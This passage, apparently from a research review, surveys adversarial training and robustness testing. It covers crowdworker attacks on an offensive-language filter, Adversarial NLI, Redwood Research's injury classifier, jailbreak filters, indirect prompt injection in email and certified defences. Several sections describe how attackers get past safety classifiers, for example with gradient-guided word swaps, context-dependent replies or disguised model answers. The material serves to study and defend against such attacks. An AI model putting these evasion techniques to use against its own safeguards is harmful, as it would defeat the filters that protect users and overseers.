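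Salman and colleagues used only alterations that survived being sent as real text messages. They sent spam from a newly registered SIM card to phones running commercial filtering apps, so the sender's reputation would not affect the result. Real spammers also have to get past the phone company's checks on senders and message volumes. A failure ratio for the app alone may therefore overstate how much spam reaches users.

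### The case for a narrow threat model

Researchers have good reasons to keep using narrow limits despite these problems. Tramèr and colleagues acknowledge that researchers limit the size of a change to make concrete progress possible. If any change is allowed, someone has to decide the correct label of every altered input, as the forty people did for the digits. With a small fixed limit, the tester can usually keep the original label and attack thousands of images automatically. Other researchers can then repeat the test or refute the claim with a single stronger attack. They can also use the same limit to compare a network from 2017 with one from 2026.

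A broader test also needs fixed rules. Kang and colleagues use six attacks to measure robustness to unforeseen attacks, and they ask developers not to train against these six, because the attacks would then no longer be unforeseen. Even a good score is not evidence that a model would withstand every other attack.

The narrow limit works well for comparing training methods on the same problem. It is a poor guide to how far to push the training, because the networks with the best per-pixel scores were not the best against unforeseen attacks, and the digit networks made more invariance errors as the limit rose. Narrow training still helped outside its limit in Kang and colleagues' test, where training at a limit of 4 tripled the score against attacks the network had never seen. To find where this benefit starts to shrink, a developer must also test changes that were not part of the training.

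## Attack and retraining with human and language-model attackers

When people or language models write the attacks, somebody has to label each new input, and attacks become slow and expensive to produce. Some studies therefore report how long a successful attack takes, as well as how often attacks succeed.

### Crowdworkers against an offensive-language filter

In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) paid crowdworkers to attack a filter for offensive messages. The filter was a version of BERT trained on about 115,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Workers had to write messages that they considered offensive but the filter would mark as safe. They could earn up to five points per session and had two tries at each point.

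In each round, the researchers collected 1,000 successful messages, added them to the training data along with nine times as many harmless messages from friendly chats, and retrained the filter. After three rounds, they ran a fourth in which workers wrote replies within a conversation. The filter the workers attacked in that round read only the reply.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Conversation |
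|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages that got past the latest filter | 74.3% | 31.7% | 19.1% | 78.2% |
| Messages that got past the original filter | 74.3% | 75.8% | 83.2% | 94.5% |
| Average points, out of 5 | 4.56 | 2.56 | 1.6 | 2.89 |

The first row is a failure ratio on fresh examples, because the workers could see the latest filter's answers and adjust their messages. Retraining made the filter harder to fool. The workers had not become worse at writing attacks, since the original filter, used as a control in the second row, missed at least as many messages in rounds 2 and 3 as in round 1.

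Workers could still easily fool the filters if they kept trying. In round 3, 18.3% of messages got past both filters, which the rules required for a point. If tries were independent, a worker with ten tries would succeed at least once 87% of the time.

Most of the progress disappeared when the workers moved to conversations. A reply such as "yes, you should" is harmless by itself but cruel as an answer to some questions, and a filter applied only to the reply can't distinguish the two cases. The two measures for this round are hard to reconcile, since two tries at a success rate of about 77% would give an average of 4.7 points, not 2.89. But by both measures, conversations were easier to attack than single messages had been in round 3.

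Dinan and colleagues also tested each version of the filter on stored attacks from every round. They scored it with *F1*, which combines the share of offensive messages that the filter catches (recall) with the share of flagged messages that really are offensive (precision):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

As a comparison, they trained another filter on 3,000 offensive messages that workers had written without a filter to beat.

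| Test messages | Original | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 | Trained on ordinary offensive messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 attacks | 0 | 71.8 | 79.0 | 78.2 | 68.6 |
| Round 2 attacks | 0 | 0 | 64.4 | 62.1 | 31.8 |
| Round 3 attacks | 0 | 32.1 | 0 | 59.9 | 13.7 |
| Ordinary offensive messages | 68.1 | 83.0 | 85.3 | 83.7 | 88.0 |
| Wikipedia comments | 83.3 | 81.3 | 78.9 | 78.0 | 82.1 |

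The zeros are there by design, because each round kept only messages that had fooled both the original filter and the latest one. This is why, in the third row, the filter from after round 1 scores 32.1 on the round 3 attacks while its successor scores 0, even though workers found the successor harder to fool. The same selection effect makes an untrained copy of an image classifier look robust against stored examples.

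Training on ordinary offensive messages helped against the round 1 attacks but did little against later ones, which were different kinds of message. Profanity appeared in 18.2% of the ordinary offensive messages, 2.6% of the round 1 attacks and 1.2% of the round 3 attacks. The word "not" became more common, and workers used more figures of speech and more insults that depend on knowledge of the world.

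F1 on Wikipedia comments, shown in the last row of the table, fell from 83.3 to 78.0 over the three rounds. F1 alone doesn't show whether the filter missed more offensive comments or flagged more harmless ones. The attack tests would have missed many false alarms, because all the attacks were offensive and all the harmless messages came from polite conversations between strangers. A filter could have become more likely to flag any message containing words like "not" and still scored well.

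### Three rounds of Adversarial NLI

In a task with balanced labels, a classifier can't improve its score just by becoming stricter. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) used natural language inference, in which a model reads a passage and decides whether a statement about it is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. Each writer received a passage and one of these three labels, then wrote statements with that label until the model got one wrong or the writer had used every allowed try, five in the first round and ten in later rounds.

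At least two other people checked every apparent failure. The researchers discarded a statement if the checkers couldn't agree on its label, and relabelled it if they agreed that the writer was wrong.

| Round | Model under attack | Statements the model seemed to get wrong | Failures that checkers confirmed | Average tries per confirmed failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | 29.7% | 18.3% | 3.4 |
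| 2 | Several RoBERTa models | 16.6% | 8.1% | 6.4 |
| 3 | Several RoBERTa models, retrained | 17.5% | 8.6% | 6.4 |
| 3, Wikipedia passages only | Same | 14.8% | 6.9% | 7.4 |

The checkers did not confirm 38% of the apparent failures in round 1 and about half of those in rounds 2 and 3. This increase is to be expected as a model improves, because real failures become rarer while writers keep making mistakes. Without the checks, the failure ratio would have been about twice as high in the later rounds.

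The drop between rounds 1 and 2 is only partly due to adversarial training, because Nie and colleagues also switched from BERT to RoBERTa, a stronger language model, and added another ordinary dataset. Between rounds 2 and 3 the kind of model stayed the same, and the confirmed failure ratio on Wikipedia passages fell only from 8.1% to 6.9%. The overall ratio rose slightly because round 3 also used news, fiction and other kinds of text.

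Training on the early rounds helped BERT only slightly against later attacks. Attackers targeted BERT only in round 1, so the later test statements were not selected for fooling it. Before any adversarial training, it got 28.8% of the round 3 test statements right. Training on round 1 raised this to 29.3%, and adding round 2 raised it to 33.4%, about the same as guessing. Only training on the round 3 data brought a large gain, to 46.1%. BERT had meanwhile improved from 0% to 57.3% on the round 1 test, so a developer who tested only on old attacks would have seen much more progress.

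Some of what RoBERTa learned was also specific to the writers. The researchers kept some writers' statements out of the training data and used them only for testing. After all three rounds, RoBERTa got 53.7% of the full test set right but only 49.7% of these writers' statements.

Adversarial training hardly changed RoBERTa's accuracy on standard test sets. The model got 92.6% of the statements right on one set whether or not its training included the adversarial data, and its accuracy on another changed by less than half a percentage point.

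### Data built against one model

Adversarial data contain only the mistakes of the model that people attacked. Another model may make different mistakes, so a test set collected this way can make the attacked model look worse by comparison. The data may also be less useful for training a newer model, which might not make the same mistakes.

Nie and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by training several RoBERTa models with different random seeds and picking one at random for each of a writer's attempts, so that a trick that worked on only one model would often fail. They found that other versions of RoBERTa also did worse than guessing on the writers' statements, and concluded that the writers had found faults common to that class of model.

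The test sets still seem somewhat biased against the model that the writers attacked. Trained on the same data, RoBERTa beat XLNet, a language model with a different design, by 73.8% to 67.6% on the round 1 test, for which writers had attacked BERT. RoBERTa was also slightly better on ordinary test sets. But XLNet led by 50.7% to 48.9% on round 2 and by 48.3% to 44.4% on round 3, where writers had attacked RoBERTa. The round 2 and 3 tests probably exaggerate RoBERTa's weaknesses, although XLNet's leads are small.

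Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, tested whether many rounds would produce more generally useful training data. They reduced the inference task to ten passages and two labels, which let them finish a round in about a day. Over 20 rounds, separate groups of workers wrote 11,000 statements in each of three ways:

- With no model to fool.
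- Against a model that stayed the same throughout.
- Against a model that the researchers retrained after every round.

Other workers checked the labels, which left about 7,000 to 7,700 statements per group. For the test, the researchers and invited experts wrote 1,000 statements without using a model, and later removed 21 with doubtful labels. This avoids the selection effect, because no model's errors determined what went into the test.

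For the first four rounds, the ordinary statements were the most useful training data. After 20 rounds, the model trained on statements written against a changing opponent got 84.4% of the test right. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary statements, so the latter got about 79% right. Individual people averaged 93.2%. Adversarial statements cost about twice as much to collect, but Wallace and colleagues found that a small number of them was better value than a large number of ordinary ones.

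The researchers then trained ALBERT, a different language model, on each collection. Its accuracy was 83.1% with the ordinary statements, 84.6% with those written against a fixed model and 85.8% with those written against a changing one. The adversarial data therefore helped a model that nobody had attacked, but statements written against a changing model gave ALBERT a gain of 2.7 points over ordinary ones, about half the gain of roughly 5.5 points for RoBERTa, the model under attack.

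The workers who faced a changing model also wrote longer and more varied statements, with fewer of the accidental clues that let a model predict the label from the statement alone. Twenty rounds improved the model on the ten passages, but there was no sign that it got better at inference in general. On two outside test sets, models trained on any of the three collections did about as well as the model had done before the experiment.

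The share of attempts that fooled the changing model fell over the rounds, while the share that fooled the fixed model stayed roughly level. The failure ratio on fresh attacks could therefore fall without any improvement outside the passages that workers had used.

### Redwood Research's injury classifier

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, aimed for a system that would never fail as far as its researchers could tell. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes the task they used. A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth, and the artificial "catastrophe" was a fourth sentence that introduced an injury to any character. A classifier checked each proposed sentence, and the system kept generating new ones until the classifier accepted one.

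The researchers first trained the classifier on 166,210 story excerpts that contractors had labelled. They then ran three rounds of attack, each with a different method:

1. Contractors wrote injurious passages by hand while watching the classifier's score. This gave 1,492 training examples.
2. GPT-3, a language model, paraphrased the successful passages, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that still fooled the classifier. This gave 12,514 examples.
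3. Contractors rewrote passages with the help of software, which gave 4,904 examples.

The software in the third round highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score, as measured by the size of each word's gradient. When a contractor clicked on a word, the software listed plausible replacements, ranked by how much they would lower the score. The contractor still had to make sure that the passage described an injury, so that its label stayed correct. The researchers also tried to train a language model to attack the classifier on its own, but failed.

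People labelled all the new examples, including the paraphrases, because a rewritten sentence may no longer describe an injury. The researchers removed an equal number of original excerpts each time they added adversarial ones, so that a larger training set could not explain any improvement.

They measured success by the average time that contractors needed to find a new failure.

| | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
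|---|---|---|
| Time per failure, with the software | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Time per failure, without it | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Injurious completions missed on ordinary text | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless completions rejected on ordinary text | 25.5% | 24.5% |

Contractors could submit only passages that fooled the classifier they were attacking, so the failure ratio on those passages was 100% for every version. The time they needed to find a failure could still vary between versions, and it doubled, which shows progress against new attacks. But a contractor with the software could still find about 18 failures in an eight-hour day, down from about 37.

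On ordinary text, both versions missed 2 injuries in about 100,000 completions. By that measure, the original classifier was already excellent and adversarial training did not improve it. A tester sampling completions at random would need about 50,000 to find one failure, while a contractor needed less than half an hour. Ziegler and colleagues point out that random sampling is a very inefficient way to compare classifiers this reliable, since their best and worst versions differed by one error.

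The final classifier caught most of the stored attacks on earlier versions. Attacks on the final classifier worked almost as well on the earlier ones, so its remaining faults were mostly old ones that training had not removed. Attacks on the final classifier also seemed less blatant. A contractor fooled the original classifier with a character who had lost a hand, while a passage that fooled the final version only implied that someone's father had died. That judgement rests on ten passages per version, which one researcher rated without knowing which classifier each had fooled.

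The team later judged its first public account of the project too positive. The project had fallen well short of a system that never failed, and adversarial training had not reduced the rate of random failures or eliminated blatant ones. In about 40 minutes with the software, a team member wrote a passage with an explicit violent death, and the final classifier rated it almost certainly harmless.

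The team also suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the attacks. The contractors had often repeated a few simple tactics, and the team had updated the classifier only once during the software-assisted round. Frequent retraining would have made those tactics useless sooner and pushed contractors to find others. The instructions may also have been a problem, because contractors were rewarded for getting a low score from the classifier, which is easiest to do with borderline injuries. The team's own choices could explain the disappointing result, so it did not conclude that adversarial training can't work.

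### Imitating human attackers

Paying people to write every attack is expensive, so Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues trained a language model to write more attacks like the human ones (*Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, 2023). They used about 16,900 examples from the first round of Adversarial NLI. Their simpler method, direct imitation, trained the model to reproduce the human attacker's statement when given a passage and a label.

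Direct imitation often produced statements with the wrong label. The researchers therefore developed a second method, in which a small classifier uses the writing model's internal activity after each word to steer the next one towards the intended label. The resulting statements mostly recombine phrases from the human attacks.

The researchers added each method's output to the training data of a BERT classifier already trained on the human attacks, then tested the classifier on human attacks from all three rounds. They did the same with TextFooler, the word-replacement attack. In the table, attack success counts only examples with correct labels. The researchers estimated the share of correct labels from 100 examples per method.

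| Examples added | Attack success before retraining | Correct labels | Accuracy, round 1 | Accuracy, round 2 | Accuracy, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 44.1% | 32.5% | 29.4% |
| TextFooler | 98% | 51% | 24.1% | 27.9% | 30.3% |
| Direct imitation | 87% | 39% | 48.2% | 39.1% | 40.2% |
| Steered imitation | 88% | 78% | 50.1% | 43.4% | 39.9% |

TextFooler had the highest failure ratio of the three attacks but produced the least useful training data. Training on its examples lowered accuracy on the first two rounds and raised it by less than a point on the third.

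The share of correct labels also didn't reliably predict how much the examples would help. Only 39% of direct imitation's labels were correct, which is a smaller share than TextFooler's and not much better than chance with three possible labels, yet direct imitation raised accuracy on rounds 2 and 3 by about 7 and 11 points. Similarity to human attacks was no more reliable in round 2. TextFooler's examples were closer to that round's human attacks on an automatic measure of how closely two collections of texts resemble each other, but the direct imitations helped more.

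Three methods are too few to show that success, labels and similarity never matter. Steered imitation, for example, had by far the most correct labels and gave the best result in two of the three rounds. Sinha and colleagues claim only that a better score on one of these measures doesn't guarantee better training data, and they call for more research into why. They think training data should be judged by whether it helps against later attacks by people.

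Learning from human attacks seemed necessary. When the same two methods imitated ordinary inference data instead, direct imitation made the classifier worse on rounds 1 and 2, and steered imitation helped only a little on the later rounds. About 1,000 human examples were enough to improve accuracy somewhat on the later rounds, although accuracy on round 1 fell slightly.

However, people had written the later attacks years earlier to fool RoBERTa models, and nobody attacked the improved classifier itself. The best accuracy, 43.4%, is only ten points above guessing. In a second experiment, on hate speech, steered imitation improved the score on later rounds by no more than the measurement uncertainty. The extra training also reduced accuracy on ordinary inference data, a drawback the researchers acknowledge.

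### False alarms and what they cost

A filter can achieve a failure ratio of zero by blocking everything. Less extreme versions of this are easy to miss. For example, lowering the threshold for blocking stops more attacks even if the classifier has learned nothing, but it also rejects more harmless inputs.

The number of extra false alarms for each extra attack blocked depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose a filter reads a million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. It blocks 95 of the harmful requests and 0.5% of the harmless ones, or about 5,000. After retraining, it blocks 99 of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones, or about 10,000. The failure ratio has fallen from 5% to 1%, but the filter now raises about 1,250 more false alarms for each of the four extra harmful requests it blocks, and 99% of the requests it blocks are harmless.

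To check whether a retrained classifier has learned or only become stricter, a developer can adjust the thresholds until the old and new classifiers reject the same share of harmless inputs, then compare their failures. The four versions of the injury classifier came close to this, with false alarm rates between 24.5% and 27.8%, so a much stricter filter cannot have caused the improvement.

Rejecting a quarter of harmless completions is a very high error rate, but it did little damage in that task because the language model replaced each rejected sentence before the reader saw it. The classifier rejected 50% to 60% of the sentences proposed, so the system had to write a little over two for each one accepted. People preferred the filtered sentences to unfiltered ones about 49% of the time, so Ziegler and colleagues could block any sentence to which the classifier gave more than about a 0.2%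 chance of injury. They doubt that such strict thresholds would work for every kind of writing. For example, a chatbot that refused a quarter of its users' legitimate questions would be of little use.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, built a filter for this more demanding setting. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how the filter defends against universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that make a model answer many different forbidden questions. The developers write a "constitution" listing the kinds of content the filter should block or allow, then use it to generate artificial training examples. They can respond to a new threat by changing the list and generating more data. Human attackers spent thousands of hours testing the filter.

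It uses one classifier to read the user's request and another to read the model's answer as the model writes it. The second makes disguising a request less effective, because a forbidden answer remains recognisable however the user phrased the question. To limit false alarms, the developers also train on large collections of harmless requests and answers. They therefore add both harmful and harmless examples, whereas Dinan and colleagues' attackers supplied only offensive ones.

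An attacker can respond by getting the model to disguise its answer as well. The answer may then look harmless alone but be clearly harmful when read with the question, like the replies that defeated the offensive-language filter. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the successor, therefore evaluates each answer in the context of the conversation. It also uses *probes*, small classifiers that monitor the language model's internal activity instead of its text.

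Using two classifiers in sequence also reduces the compute needed for checking. The first uses little compute and examines every exchange, while the second uses more and examines only what the first has flagged. If the second uses 20 times as much compute as the first, and the first flags 5% of exchanges, the average falls from 20 units per exchange to 2. Blocking only when both classifiers flag an exchange also reduces false alarms. But the second classifier never examines an attack that the first one misses. If the first catches 99% of attacks and the second catches 95% of those, the pair catches 94%. The developers therefore have to make the first classifier very sensitive and accept that most of its alarms will be false.

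*Constitutional Classifiers++* concludes that the new system protects well against universal jailbreaks while meeting the strict limits on false alarms and computation that a public product requires. This is the developers' own assessment. When Nasr and colleagues re-tested other published defences, most failed against attackers who had adapted to them.

False alarms are harder to define for prompt injections, the subject of Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). An email that asks its reader to forward a file may be an attack on an AI assistant or an identically worded message from a colleague. The correct response depends on who sent the email and what the user asked the assistant to do. Training on attack emails alone could teach the assistant to ignore useful instructions, so a test also needs harmless emails that contain requests.

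The training data for jailbreak filters have a similar gap if the harmless examples are too easy. *Constitutional Classifiers++* suggests adding attacks that other programs have generated, and examples that look more like the traffic a public product receives. Training on these would help the filter catch attacks it still misses and recognize unusual requests that are harmless.

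## Stronger tests, certificates and the progress they show

Researchers now test image classifiers with a standard set of attacks, and for some classifiers they can prove that no permitted change to an image will cause an error. Both methods show that adversarial training has improved since 2017, though the best classifiers still misclassify about a quarter of attacked images in a simple ten-class task.

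### AutoAttack

Many mistaken claims of robustness relied on badly tuned attacks. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) proposed replacing them with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with fixed settings, so testers don't have to tune them.

Two of the four attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. They start with steps of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole range of permitted changes. At set checkpoints, the program counts how many recent steps raised the loss. If fewer than 75% did, it halves the step size and goes back to the best point so far.

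These two versions use different losses, because a classifier with very large scores can disable the usual one. Suppose a classifier gives three classes scores of 5, 3 and 1, and the first class is correct. The cross-entropy loss turns these scores into a probability of 0.87 for the correct class, and its gradient is useful to an attacker. If the developer multiplies every score by 100, the classifier gives the same answers as before, but a computer rounds the probability to 1 and the gradient to zero. The second version of PGD therefore uses

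loss = −(correct score − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score).

The loss is −0.5 for both sets of scores and becomes positive only when a wrong class has the highest score. AutoAttack uses a variant of this loss that targets nine wrong classes one at a time. One CIFAR-10 network had 79.7% accuracy under the cross-entropy version of the attack and 41.2% under the other.

The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that flips the answer. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries random changes, keeps those that help, and stops after 5,000 queries.

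AutoAttack combines the four attacks and counts an image as a failure if any of them succeeds, because one adversarial example proves that the classifier is vulnerable on that image. The attacks fail in different cases. Against a network with the k-winners-take-all defence, FAB found no adversarial examples and left accuracy at 79.3%, the two versions of PGD reduced it to 40.0% and 32.3%, and Square Attack reduced it to 20.4%. The four attacks together reduced it to 18.5%.

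Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks that involve no randomness. For 48 of them, AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for 8. For the remaining network, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher, and its developers had used an attack that needed far more computation. The robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network fell by only three points, from 47.0% to 44.0%.

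On handwritten digits, Square Attack, which uses no gradients, did at least as well as every gradient attack on all nine networks. This is a sign of gradient masking, and a tester who used only gradient attacks would have overestimated their robustness. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences but do not claim that it is the strongest possible attack.

### Results since 2017

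RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack or any stronger reported attack. The table compares early networks with later results. Its CIFAR-10 leaderboard figures are from April 2026. The later ImageNet figures are averages over the 30 robust networks that *VanillaBench* examined, so the best of these networks must be more robust than the table shows.

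| Images and limit per pixel | Early network: clean | Early network: attacked | Later: clean | Later: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 87.1% | 44.0% | 93.7% (best) | 73.7% (best) |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 53.8% | 19.0% | 75.2% (best) | 42.7% (best) |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 63.4% | 27.6% | 73.1% (average) | 46.7% (average) |

Mądry and colleagues' early CIFAR-10 network had a failure rate of 56%, and newer networks have cut it to 26%. Clean accuracy also rose, so the added robustness did not come with more mistakes on ordinary images.

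Better training accounts for about half of the gain on CIFAR-10. A network with the same design as Mądry and colleagues' reached 58.0% in 2022 without extra training images. Much of that improvement was already available from early stopping. Rice and colleagues' network, which used it, scores 53.4%, although it is twice as wide. The remaining 16 points came with larger networks and hundreds of millions of synthetic training images.

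ImageNet networks have also improved through changes to their design. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, found that networks became more robust when a few convolutional layers replaced the layer that first cuts an image into patches. The benefit was greater against kinds of image change not used in training.

Robust networks are still less accurate than ordinary ones on clean images. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks in *VanillaBench* average 93.7% on clean images, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary network. The gap is 13 points on ImageNet and 21 on CIFAR-100. Some of this gap comes from the robust networks' older designs. When *VanillaBench* compared all the robust networks with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, the average gaps were 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100.

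### Whether AutoAttack is still enough

Since 2020, developers have known that their defences will be tested with AutoAttack, and a defence can do well against it without being equally robust to other attacks. MeanSparse, which modifies a network after training, raised the leading CIFAR-10 network's score under AutoAttack from 73.7% to 75.3%. An attack adapted to the modification lowered the score to 73.1%, slightly below the original. *VanillaBench* still treats 75.3% as the best result. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench lists a similar fall, from 44.8% to 42.3%, for a MeanSparse network that would otherwise rank first.

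Other corrections were larger. The figure for a defence based on differential equations fell from 71.3% to 64.2%, and the figure for the k-winners-take-all network fell from 18.5% to 7.4%. The RobustBench leaderboard flags potentially unreliable results. *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced it, invites outsiders to submit adaptive attacks so that developers do not tune their defences to one suite of attacks. The leaderboard also restricts defences that randomise their outputs or run an optimisation for each input, because they often make gradient attacks harder without making the classifier much more robust.

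AutoAttack can also mislead a tester who makes examples on one network and tries them on another. Pintor and colleagues note that when AutoAttack fails to fool the first network, it returns the original image. The tester therefore never tries the altered image, which might have fooled the second network.

These problems affect particular defences more than the overall trend. The leading CIFAR-10 network has the same score in both columns, so nobody has reported to RobustBench an attack that does better against it than AutoAttack.

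### Scaling and human performance

That network comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They wanted to know whether larger networks and more data would eventually solve the CIFAR-10 task. They trained networks of 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images and fitted the formula

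loss = *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β + *E*,

where *N* is the number of weights, *D* is the number of training images, and the other symbols are constants. Adding weights shrinks the first term, and adding images shrinks the second. *E* remains however large both become, and it is higher if the synthetic images are less realistic.

The formula helped Bartoldson and colleagues choose better combinations of network and dataset. For the same amount of computation, a network with 79 million weights beat the previous leader, which had 267 million, by about one point. But the formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect images. They estimate that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 leading processors. Their best network took a little over 10²¹, so the estimate extrapolates far beyond the experiments.

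To see whether people have a similar limit, three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked test images that fooled the best network. The team judged 727 of them invalid because they no longer clearly showed their labelled class. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network, whether or not they were confident. Such an image counts as a failure only because the tester kept the original label. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues had found that attacks could change the correct label of handwritten digits at much larger limits, but these images stayed within the usual 8/255.

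Removing the 727 invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that average human accuracy on the full attacked test set is 90.5%, assuming that people would get all 7,371 images that the network classified correctly right as well. That is suggestively close to the predicted limit of 90%, but three researchers are a very small sample. The comparison also favours people, because AutoAttack altered the images to fool the network rather than people.

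### Proving that no attack succeeds

A *certificate* is a proof that no permitted change to an input alters the classifier's answer, which a failed attack does not provide. If the answer is also correct, the input is certainly robust.

Suppose a tester has 1,000 images. A program certifies 400 of them as robust, and an attack fools the classifier on another 400, leaving 200 undecided. Robust accuracy is therefore between 40%, the certified share, and 60%, the share that survives the attack. A better attack can lower the upper bound, and a better proof can raise the lower one. Without the certificates, the tester would know only that robust accuracy is at most 60%.

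*Bound propagation* calculates a range that contains the classifier's scores for every change the attacker is permitted to make. For the three-weight classifier from the FGSM example, the score is 0.3 and can move by at most 3.5 × ε. At ε = 0.1 it stays between −0.05 and 0.65. This range includes negative scores, so there is no certificate, and FGSM flips the answer. At ε = 0.08 the range is 0.02 to 0.58, so the score is always positive and no attack within that limit can succeed.

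For a neural network, the program computes a range for every unit in the first layer, then uses those ranges to compute the next layer's, and so on to the output. It issues a certificate if the ranges guarantee that the correct class's score is above all the others. The ranges can be much too wide. Suppose an input *x* can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, two units in the first layer both copy it, and the output is the first unit minus the second plus 0.1. The output is always 0.1. But a program that tracks only the ranges allows the first unit to be 0.4 while the second is 0.6, so it calculates that the output could be −0.1 and cannot certify this classifier, even though it is perfectly robust.

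Developers can avoid much of this slack by training a network so that its ranges stay narrow. Croce and Hein tested one such digit classifier at ε = 0.3. Its certified accuracy was 93.32% and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%, so only 64 of the 10,000 test images were neither certified nor successfully attacked.

The same approach reduced accuracy far more on photographs. RobustBench lists a CIFAR-10 network, published in 2020, with 32.24% certified accuracy and 32.64% under AutoAttack. Its robustness is therefore known almost exactly, but it classifies only 44.7% of clean images correctly. Mądry and colleagues' network classifies about the same share correctly under attack, though without a proof.

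### Randomized smoothing

Bound propagation becomes harder as networks grow. *Randomized smoothing* avoids looking inside the network. The developer adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and uses the most common answer. This procedure defines a new classifier, called the smoothed classifier.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a tight guarantee for Gaussian noise. If the leading class gets a share *p* of the votes, and *p* is more than half, then a simple form of the guarantee is

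certified distance = σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share *p* of the area to its left. If σ = 0.5 and the leading class gets 84% of the votes, Φ⁻¹(*p*) is about 1, so the certified distance is about 0.5. If it gets 99%, the distance is about 1.16.

Moving the image slightly also moves its cloud of noisy copies slightly, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap and the votes can change only by a limited amount. They change most if the boundary between the classes is flat and the attacker moves the image straight towards it. The formula gives the distance at which the leading class would lose its majority in that case.

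Nobody can compute *p* exactly, so the tester estimates it from a sample, and the certificate holds only with a chosen level of confidence. Even if 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the tester can use the rule of three to claim only that *p* is at least about 99.7%, at 95% confidence. That limits the certified distance to about 2.75σ. With 100,000 copies the limit is still only about 4σ. More noise gives a larger distance but makes the image harder to recognise.

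Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet test images against changes with a total distance below 0.5. At the time, smoothing was the only certified defence that anyone had made work on ImageNet. But 0.5 is a small distance for an image with about 150,000 pixel values. An attacker who spread it evenly could change each value by only a third of a brightness level. Changing every value by 4/255, as the ImageNet attacks in the earlier table are allowed to do, gives a total distance of about 6.

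*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) reports that combining smoothing with adversarial training has produced larger certified distances. It also describes other kinds of noise that certify differently shaped sets of changes, and results on the limits of smoothing.

An attacker can also use smoothing certificates. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) measures the strength of an adversarial example by how far the image can be changed further, in any direction, while the smoothed classifier provably keeps giving the wrong answer.

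### What it costs to break a classifier

A certificate holds even against an attacker with unlimited computing power. Most real attackers have limits, so a classifier may be good enough if breaking it takes more computation than they can use. The tester can measure this by running an attack for longer and longer and plotting the failure ratio against the computation used.

Plotting the failure rate against the number of attack queries can change which classifier looks safer. Suppose filter A fails on 10% of attacked inputs after 100 queries each and on 80% after 10,000, while filter B fails on 20% and 30% respectively. Filter A is safer against an attacker who stops at 100 queries per input, but much less safe against one who continues to 10,000.

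A similar curve uses the size of the change. For each image, the tester finds the smallest successful change, then plots the share of images that the classifier still gets right at each limit. Suppose the smallest changes for ten images are 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 9, 10, 12, 14 and 20 brightness levels. After retraining at a limit of 8, they are 7 for four images and 9 for the other six. Robust accuracy at that limit has risen from 50% to 60%, but at a limit of 10 it has fallen from 30% to zero. The curve would show both results, whereas a score at a limit of 8 alone would show only the improvement.

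In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) compared attack and adversarial training by their computing budgets. They turned language models of 7.6 million to 14 billion weights into classifiers for tasks such as detecting spam. Their main attack, GCG, used a ten-token string for each input.

Each round of adversarial training added 200 new examples to a pool, then trained the model on a mix of clean inputs and examples from the pool. On several tasks the failure ratio fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds, and later below 5%. Accuracy on clean inputs usually stayed the same or improved. But the failure ratio rose smoothly again as the attacker put in more effort.

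Howe and colleagues then asked how much computation an attacker needs to reach a 2% success rate. For every model size they studied, doubling the computation used for adversarial training increased the amount the attacker needed, but less than doubled it. In the spam task, for example, the defender would have to increase training computation faster and faster to keep up with an attacker whose computation grew steadily. If the computation needed for an attack grew with the square root of the computation used for training, a hundredfold increase in training would increase the attacker's requirement only tenfold.

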